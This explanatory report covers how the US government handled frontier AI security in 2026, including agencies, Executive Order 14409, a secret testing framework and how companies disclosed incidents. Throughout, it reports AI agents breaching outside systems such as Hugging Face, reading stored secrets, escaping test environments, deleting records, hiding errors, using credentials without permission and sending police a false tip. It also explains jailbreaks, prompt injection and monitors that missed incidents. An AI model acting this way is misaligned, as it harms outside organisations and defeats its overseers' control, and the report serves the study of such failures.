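# How the US government manages security risks from frontier AI models, and how company incident disclosures affect policy

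## Frontier models, their security risks and the agencies involved

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. No single US law or agency governs the security of these models. Federal officials test some of them before release, control exports, prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, and publish voluntary guidance. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, which *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) surveys. The subject drew more political attention in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and from the summer several companies disclosed that their models had entered outside computer systems during tests.

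### Models and the companies that build them

The definition of a frontier model changes as the field advances, so a model that led in 2024 no longer qualifies. A developer is a company that trains such models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. It also counts Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as developers of frontier models.

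All of these companies are private, so officials who want to know how a model behaves, or what went wrong with it, usually have to find out from the company that made it. Government laboratories built the first nuclear weapons and Pentagon research produced the early internet, but private companies developed frontier AI. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, reported that private companies owned almost 94 percent of the computing power located in the United States, and that a handful of firms held most of the technical expertise.

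A model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets during training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Most American developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can watch for abuse and switch a model off. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run, and its developer can't take them back. An internal model is one that a developer tests or uses inside the company but has not released. Internal models can still cause trouble outside the company because developers often run them as agents. An agent is software that gives a model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it carry out long tasks by itself.

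Developers try to prevent that trouble with a test environment, an isolated computer system in which a model's actions do not reach the outside world. A test environment might contain a simulated company network for the model to attack, or a copy of a website. If someone leaves an internet connection open by mistake, however, a model instructed to break into a fictional company may target a real one.

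On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "super intelligence", or SI, the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026; White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Official documents from that autumn use the new term, but only the name has changed, so an "SI agent" in a federal document is an AI agent.

### Four security risks

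People can misuse a model to attack computers. The model does what its user wants, and the harm comes from the user's purpose. For example, a criminal might have a model search a hospital's network for out-of-date software and write the code to exploit it. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking and cybersecurity agency, warned in its *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) that criminals and foreign hacking groups increasingly use AI to break into systems faster and more often. The NSA also checked the guide's recommended defences, which include prompt patching and multi-factor login, against AI-generated attack plans and judged that they were still effective.

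Released models have safeguards against this, mostly training to refuse dangerous requests and filters that block them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past those safeguards. For example, a model might refuse to write a program that steals passwords, but write working code when the user presents the request as a scene in a novel about hackers. Jailbreaks and misuse often occur together, but either can occur alone. Plenty of misuse needs no jailbreak, since a request to scan a network for flaws looks the same whether or not the user owns the network. A researcher may also jailbreak a model only to show the developer that it is possible.

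A developer cannot control how a stolen copy of its model is used. An intruder, or an employee with the right access, who copies the weights from a company's servers can run the model unmonitored on private hardware and train it to stop refusing requests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a June 2026 memorandum from President Trump directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technology.

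The remaining risk is that a model takes harmful actions nobody asked for, and it produced most of the news in the second half of 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October, which involved no hacker or jailbreak. Anthropic had set a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

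Federal agencies now call such events "control incidents". In October 2026 the NSA published voluntary guidance with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), defines a control incident as a significant, "uninstructed" action by an agent that breaches the limits its operator has set on the task or weakens people's means of overseeing it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent follows commands that an attacker has hidden in a web page, a trick known as prompt injection, the agencies count the agent's actions as instructed, so the attack is not by itself a control incident.

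This definition differs from the older one of a cybersecurity incident because it concerns harm caused by an AI system, rather than harm to information or a computer system. An agent that breaks into another company's network on its own initiative causes both kinds of incident. Otto (2026) described such a case in *OpenAI*, an article for the news site CyberScoop, in which OpenAI's agents worked together to breach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment causes a control incident but perhaps no cybersecurity incident. The definition can apply even if no one outside the developer is harmed. NIST, NSA and CISA also define a near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

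Sources disagree about how far these events reflect the models themselves. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) attributes the recent failures to faulty test environments, which developers could have prevented by following years-old cybersecurity standards. According to Otto, OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face breach on a systemic failure of both security and alignment (the match between what a model pursues and what its developer intends). The disagreement matters for policy because ordinary security rules would fix faulty test environments but only contain a misaligned model. In their October guidance, the agencies emphasize containment without settling the cause, advising developers to design controls that assume AI agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

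### Who does what in government

Eight public bodies recur in the events of 2026.

- The National Security Agency gathers foreign signals intelligence and works on cybersecurity, and its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those above a classified threshold of hacking ability.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST within the Commerce Department, tests AI models and writes guidance for developers.
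- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, directs the defence of civilian federal networks and helps operators of infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities to protect theirs.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates the agencies that work on it.
- The Treasury, besides managing federal finances, has the task of running a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.
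- The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, decides which technologies need a licence before a company sends them abroad or shares them with foreign nationals.
- The Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes, including unauthorised access to computers.
- California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, receives the incident reports that California law requires of frontier developers.

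Several of the federal roles come from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the White House published in June 2026. CAISI employs the government's specialists in testing AI, yet the order gives the decision on covered models to the NSA and only a consulting role to NIST. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order left the agencies' resources and technical roles unclear. CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older abbreviation remains common. The Reuters article *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials, one of them the National Cyber Director, to manage the center jointly, and that three of the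 center's senior officials would move to the White House.

A newer White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, sits above these bodies. President Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its co-chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office.

### Statutes, executive orders and voluntary agreements

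What these bodies can require of a developer depends on the kind of instrument they rely on. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. Congress can use one to impose new duties on private companies and penalize violations, and state legislatures can do the same within their own borders. These duties last until the legislature repeals them or a court strikes them down.

An executive order is a binding written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can impose duties on a private company only if the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president the power to do so. The Supreme Court set this limit in 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, when it ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by order. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs, and it relied on the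 Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, for the power to do so. A later president can rescind such an order, as President Trump did with Biden's on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

A developer can normally refuse to sign a voluntary agreement, or leave it later, without a legal penalty. Under earlier agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or make the test results public. In September 2026, technology executives signed a broader accord at the White House, which *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) described as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. A year earlier, Egan and colleagues had expected voluntary sharing to prove insufficient over time, because companies have more to lose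 from openness as their models become more dangerous and more valuable.

The three categories are less distinct in practice. Export control statutes give the Commerce Department broad powers, which it used in June 2026 to force two Anthropic models off the market. Less than two weeks earlier, the president had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress argues that Congress never explicitly authorised this use, and that government requests carry an implicit threat once one company has had its products withdrawn. On this view, the voluntary framework is voluntary "in name only". The Center is a critic of the administration, but under any president a company may comply with a request that no law obliges it to follow, because the same officials hold other powers over it.

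### How news of an incident travels

Developers can share information about an incident involving their model in three ways. A disclosure is a public statement, usually a blog post or technical paper, though someone affected by the incident can also make one. A private notice goes to the people or organisations whose systems the model interacted with. A report goes to a government body, often in confidence. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend all three as separate practices, and also advise developers to set up a channel for outsiders to tell them about incidents they have missed.

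Each disclosure route serves a different need. A hospital whose network an AI agent has entered needs technical details quickly so that it can fix the vulnerability. Officials need reports from enough companies to notice when the same safeguard keeps failing. The public needs an account detailed enough to judge, but usually gets the least detail. Anthropic disclosed its October incidents by all three routes within two days. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the company contacted the State Department on Thursday and briefed the Super Intelligence Force on Friday. It published its own account late on Friday evening, without details of the other government agencies involved.

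Events moved quickly over those two days, but they followed a longer delay. One of Anthropic's models had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and they complained about the wait. A notification deadline would have shortened only the time between detection and notice, because a developer can't report what it has not yet noticed. Frank reporting also carries legal risk, because an account of what failed and what the engineers knew at the time is, as Hoefer observes, as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

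As of early December 2026, no federal statute written for AI required developers to report incidents by any of these routes. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in September that none of the 11 bills, one of which would require incident reporting, had reached the House floor. In mid-November, Thallam described a reporting regime as something Congress could create. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI on 4 December, all of them still proposals.

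The White House has nevertheless spoken as if a duty existed. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force said that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that the process "is not optional". Its statement mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but cited no statute. Curi and colleagues noted that it also did not specify what would happen to a company that stayed silent. Older laws, such as those on computer crime, apply to AI developers as to everyone else, but only state legislatures have written a reporting duty specifically for frontier developers.

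## How the 2026 incidents at AI companies became public

No federal law required developers to report incidents, so the public learned about those of 2026 from victims, outside researchers, journalists and the developers themselves. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Most of these events had happened weeks or months earlier.

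An incident becomes public after two delays. The detection delay lasts from the incident until someone notices it, and the disclosure delay lasts from then until the first public statement.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim, went public before OpenAI, the developer. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, Hugging Face told users that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure earlier that week. The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and had reported the break-in to law enforcement. It did not know which model the attacker had used, but suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents came from a test inside OpenAI.

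When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did not know that its own models were behind the intrusion there. It was asking, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that the intruder had taken two of them. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its models were responsible. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and the other was an internal model.

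The intrusion had begun on 11 July, so Hugging Face took five days to disclose it and OpenAI took ten. OpenAI received an alert on the eighth day after the intrusion began, then needed two more days to connect its own test with the break-in and publish. OpenAI was partly lucky to find the connection when it did. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the alert came from a separate episode in which agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

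OpenAI published that technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its admission, and it changed the picture considerably. The July announcement had credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. The August account showed that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs well before the intrusion:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through an improvised channel, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.
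- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. The intrusion at Hugging Face began four days later.

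OpenAI's public admission came 56 days after the late-May observation, 24 days after the June alert and 16 days after the discovery on 5 July. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Someone had noticed the problem, but OpenAI said the leaders responsible for incident response, who had the authority to stop the tests, did not understand in early July what the agents' communication meant. It is unclear whether an earlier response would have prevented the breach. Agents also used Hugging Face accounts without permission on 26 May, but OpenAI found no evidence linking that activity to the July intrusion.

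On 28 July, a week after its first announcement, OpenAI added that the agents had also used four accounts at four other online services during the Hugging Face breach, and a few more accounts in other tests. It said it had found nothing else as severe as that breach. The August report added the attack on OpenAI's own systems, in which agents read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and access keys. The full account was not available until 46 days after the intrusion began.

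### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face case led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, that it began a review and suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. The review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By 24 July, Anthropic had identified three incidents in which its models had entered the systems of three organisations.

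The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went undetected for 85 to 114 days, depending on the exact date. Anthropic disclosed it publicly six days after detecting it. The company notified the three organisations on 27 July, three days before the public disclosure. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions and might never have learned of them without the review.

On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, earlier incident, an intrusion that had happened 221 to 251 days before, in January 2026. The intrusion was recorded in a set of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did, that the July review had missed. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate.

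Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed those. The company reported no further cases of similar or worse severity. That finding does not rule out lesser incidents, and it depends on how well Claude reviews its own transcripts. Anthropic's tests of its monitoring give some reason for caution. One type of monitor would have missed the worst of the known incidents because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

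The September account also corrected the July one, published 41 days earlier. In July, Anthropic had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had ignored considerable evidence to the contrary and acted recklessly. It also reported that one of them had deleted records and downloaded user data in bulk. The July post had mentioned only access to a database and the extraction of credentials and similar information. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed, and that it had done so partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

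The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, disclosed another incident involving an Anthropic model. It reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so this case did not involve a fault in the test environment.

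### Meta, Google and a shared testing company

Irregular, an outside company that also worked for other developers, built the tests in which all four of Anthropic's intrusions occurred. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to an Irregular spokesperson, the company had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic had alerted Irregular on 27 July, so its review may well have led the other developers to learn of their own incidents. This is an inference from the dates, since Irregular was also doing its own investigation.

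Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* describes it as the third such case in recent weeks. If Meta learned of the hack from Irregular's notice, it took between five days and about two weeks to go public.

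Google took longer to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. It did so on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported the break-ins. That was 110 to 140 days after they happened and at least 49 days after Irregular's notice. Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said that her team had contacted the affected companies. The companies may therefore have known well before the public did.

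Anthropic and Google faced problems with the same cause at about the same time, and each decided for itself when to publish. Anthropic published within a week of finding its incidents, whereas Google waited about seven weeks and spoke publicly only once a newspaper had the story. Differences in monitoring cannot explain the gap, because both companies knew about their incidents by the end of July. Google may have thought its case was less serious, since its model stopped when it identified the targets as real. It may also have wanted to finish investigating first, and Anthropic's later corrections show that waiting has some merit.

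### Cases on public websites

Some models left traces that anyone could have found. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reported that outside researchers discovered more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI agents had made in May and June on DseWiki, a German programming website. According to Stanciuc, nobody detected the edits until late August. But The Jerusalem Post noted in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals* that OpenAI did not initially report the episode, and Euronews described it in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) as secret for weeks. People at OpenAI may therefore have known before the researchers did.

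Anthropic's October disclosure concerned ordinary tasks on real websites, not a hacking exercise. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false murder tip on 18 July. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which held a police form for tips about an unsolved killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quoted Anthropic's explanation that its instructions forbade logging in or entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description.

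Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the incident. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* carried the department's account on the afternoon of 9 October, a few hours before Anthropic published its own report. The police had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators.

### The cases compared

The table shows the time from each event to its first public disclosure. Where a source gives only a month, the table shows a range, calculated using the last and first days of that month.

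| Case | Date of event | Who noticed first | Who disclosed first | Delay in days | Who suffered harm | Known notice to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI followed on 21 July | 5 (10 for OpenAI) | Hugging Face; users of other services whose accounts the agents used | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July |
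| OpenAI: German wiki | From May | Outside researchers, late August; OpenAI possibly earlier | Outside researchers, by 4 September | About 96–126 | DseWiki | None known |
| Anthropic: three intrusions | Earliest in April | Anthropic, by 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | 91–120 for the earliest | Three organisations | None known |
| Anthropic: fourth intrusion | January | Anthropic, August | Anthropic, 9 September | 221–251 | Unnamed third parties | None known |
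| Meta | Late July or earlier | Unclear; Irregular notified developers in late July | Meta, 5 August | At least 5 | One company | None known |
| Google | May | Unclear; Irregular notified developers in late July | Wall Street Journal, then Google, 18 September | 110–140 | Three companies | None known |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, late September | Philadelphia police, then Anthropic, 9 October | 83 | Philadelphia police, slightly | Police on 7 October; Super Intelligence Force on 9 October |

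Where the entry is "None known", developers may still have told the government in confidential reports. Whether state law required such reports depends on how each law defines an incident. The only early notice on record came from a victim. Officials also sought information themselves. In the last week of August, Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and that other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents.

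In Anthropic's cases, most of the delay came before detection. The earliest of its three July incidents went unnoticed for about three months, then became public within a week of being detected. The police tip took roughly ten weeks to detect and another one to three weeks to disclose. The January intrusion sat in the company's records for at least six months. In Google's case, by contrast, the 49 or more days after Irregular's notice made up a large part of the total delay.

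Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed the intrusion within days. It was monitoring its systems for attacks, and the agents had generated more than 17,000 recorded events. The organisations that Anthropic's models entered had less activity to notice, since each incident involved a single model using techniques that Anthropic described as basic.

### Why one disclosure led to others

The disclosures cluster between July and October, but the events in the table go back to January. Much of the clustering occurred because companies started looking for incidents, or were told where to look, after 21 July. The increase in headlines therefore doesn't show that models suddenly began to misbehave in the summer.

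Anthropic's review is the clearest evidence of this, because the company named OpenAI's disclosure as the reason for it and began two days later. Anthropic also urged other developers to do similar reviews. Preparing records for an outside investigator led it to find a fourth incident that its own first search had missed.

The link is weaker for the other companies. Meta went public six days after Anthropic, and Irregular had probably told it about the problem by then, but neither fact establishes why Meta disclosed. A newspaper gave Google the immediate reason to go public. On 16 September, less than two weeks after news of the German wiki, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*) and announced a new process for reporting safety problems internally. Embarrassment over the wiki may have contributed, as may the extensive review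 of past tests that OpenAI had begun after the Hugging Face breach.

### What stays hidden

Incidents that harm outsiders can become public in more ways than incidents contained within a company. A victim can notice an intrusion, a researcher can find strange edits on a website, or a reporter can call the companies involved. When a model misbehaves on a developer's own servers, usually only the developer's staff can find out, and they decide whether to disclose it. The public record therefore overrepresents incidents that harm outsiders.

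A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose developers have 100 incidents in a year, 20 of which harm outsiders. If half of those 20 become public but only a tenth of the other 80 do, the public hears of 10 harmful incidents and 8 contained ones. More than half of the known incidents harmed outsiders, although the true share is a fifth. The public would therefore overestimate how often incidents cause outside harm and, because it hears of only 18 incidents out of 100, underestimate how often models break their limits.

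The events at OpenAI fit this pattern. The warning signs of May and June, the compromised software service of early July and the 956 secrets all concerned OpenAI's own systems. The company described them in detail only in its report on the breach that harmed Hugging Face. If the agents had never reached Hugging Face, OpenAI might still have mentioned some of these events in another form, but outsiders would have had no reason to ask about them.

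Developers sometimes disclose contained incidents voluntarily. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* that OpenAI had described a separate case the day before it admitted its model's role in the breach. In that case, OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Kahn and Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that OpenAI did not say when the earlier escapes had occurred, so nobody outside the company can work out how long it took to disclose them. Anthropic had also reported that its Mythos model escaped and then emailed a researcher. The six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September also involved unreleased models. According to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, the models hid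 errors, misused credentials and moved files online.

Harm to outsiders does not guarantee discovery either. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure did not know that a model had been in their systems, and thousands of edits were publicly visible on the German wiki for months. Whether such incidents surface depends heavily on how hard the developer searches. Incident counts are therefore a poor way to compare companies, because a company that had never searched would have a clean record. Anthropic has more entries in the table than any other developer, but it also searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published the results.

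A fair comparison would require knowing how many tests each company had checked, and how thoroughly. Such figures are rarely public, but Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, ended in an intrusion. That count was incomplete because the review had missed the transcripts that contained the January case.

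## Government testing of models before release

Federal officials were testing frontier models before any of the summer's incidents became public. President Trump expanded that testing through Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. A developer's announcement about its model's abilities, rather than an incident, prompted the order.

### Mythos Preview and the dispute over the order

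Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but withheld it from the public. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* reports that the company cited the model's ability to find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Defenders have no patch ready when an attacker first uses such a flaw. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that Anthropic instead gave the model to a limited group of companies and organisations so they could look for vulnerabilities. Other developers then introduced models with similar capabilities, so these capabilities did not stay rare for long.

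For some weeks people in Washington discussed an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The White House drafted a milder, voluntary scheme that would give the government access to a model for up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI czar, had raised concerns. Some industry officials wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. On 2 June Trump signed a version that allowed up to 30 days.

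Little else changed. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period only a minor win for the technology industry, because the government would still define which models were covered and help decide who got early access. An online commentary, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, likewise described a significant loss for Sacks's side of the administration, although it called the order a mistake.

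Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo relayed, the order was a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Some of their colleagues believed it gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

### What section 3 provides

The testing provisions are in section 3 of the order, which the White House published in full. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the system. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, among others.

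Their first task was a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The order does not describe the tests, but a benchmark of this kind might measure how often a model can find a flaw in a program, write code to exploit it, or take over a simulated network unaided. It would not measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or how readily the model acts without instructions.

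The agencies also had to set the threshold for a covered frontier model, which the order does not otherwise define. The NSA director consults other officials before deciding whether a model qualifies. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which gives developers no right to see them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch an error.

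The agencies then had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask whether a model still in development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. They can also work with officials to choose those partners, whose early access is meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

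Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* says the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release, which the article calls a mistake. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners. It also sets no date for public release and no limit on how long partners can have exclusive access, so a developer and the government could in principle restrict a model to partners indefinitely.

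Section 3 ends by disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump had little choice about this, because he cited no specific statute that would support a permit system, and Just Security expects that courts would have quickly blocked one without such support. But the disclaimer limits only how officials can interpret section 3. They keep their powers under other laws, as the Commerce Department showed ten days later when it acted against Anthropic.

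### One model's path through the process

Suppose a developer called Northfield has nearly finished training a model called Kestrel. On 1 March it asks federal officials whether Kestrel is covered. The NSA runs the benchmark, and on 15 March its director decides that Kestrel is above the threshold. Northfield learns the decision but may not learn Kestrel's score or how far above the threshold it was.

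Northfield plans to give Kestrel to trusted partners on 14 April, so it gives the government access on 15 March, 30 days ahead. That is the maximum, and Northfield could have offered ten days instead. Officials use the time to find out what attacks Kestrel makes possible and which systems need patches. Meanwhile, Northfield proposes 40 customers as partners, including a hospital network and a maker of banking software, and officials agree to 35. Northfield cannot check the five refusals against any published criteria. The 35 partners get Kestrel on 14 April, and Northfield releases it to the public in June.

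If the director had found Kestrel below the threshold, Northfield could have released it at once. If officials had asked on 14 April for another month, the order would not have required Northfield to agree, though the company would have remembered what happened to Anthropic. Northfield would also not have broken any rule in section 3 if it had never contacted the government. If it had planned to publish Kestrel's weights, the testing programme would not have covered the model.

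### The framework and the lawsuit over it

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review it. After the meeting, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. The administration also had not disclosed the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

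At the 4 August meeting, officials told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models. On the same day, Cairncross told a security conference in Las Vegas that he wanted American open models to become the world's preferred choice. A voluntary review might discourage companies from building open models, which offer start-ups and researchers a cheaper alternative to the leading closed systems.

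However, the exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds. Testing before release matters most for open models because a developer cannot recall published weights. Officials can still test an open model without the developer's permission once it is public. In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, but by then anyone could use the model.

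The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued on 1 September to enforce the request. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group also wanted the names of participating companies and the framework's legal basis. The following week, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

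In response to the suit, the government handed over 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of document. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

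The government did have to list what it was withholding, and the list is informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes three kinds of record:

- The framework itself, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", has seven pages and the date 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, includes a discussion of legal authority between the National Cyber Director's office and Justice Department lawyers.
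- Twenty-eight messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

Officials were clearing trusted partners five weeks before the framework was final, so the process first ran on informal arrangements. The 24 May draft is the only record the government cited on the framework's legal authority. Officials were evidently still discussing that question nine days before Trump signed the order, and the public has not seen their answer.

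As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding the records. The arrangements may change before a court decides. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 5 October that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was taking over the White House's AI portfolio. A task force under Clayton has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

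### CAISI's shrinking public role

CAISI had been testing models for years when Trump signed the order. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration re-established it under its present name in June 2025. It started testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2024, and in May 2026 many of the other leading developers agreed to take part, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

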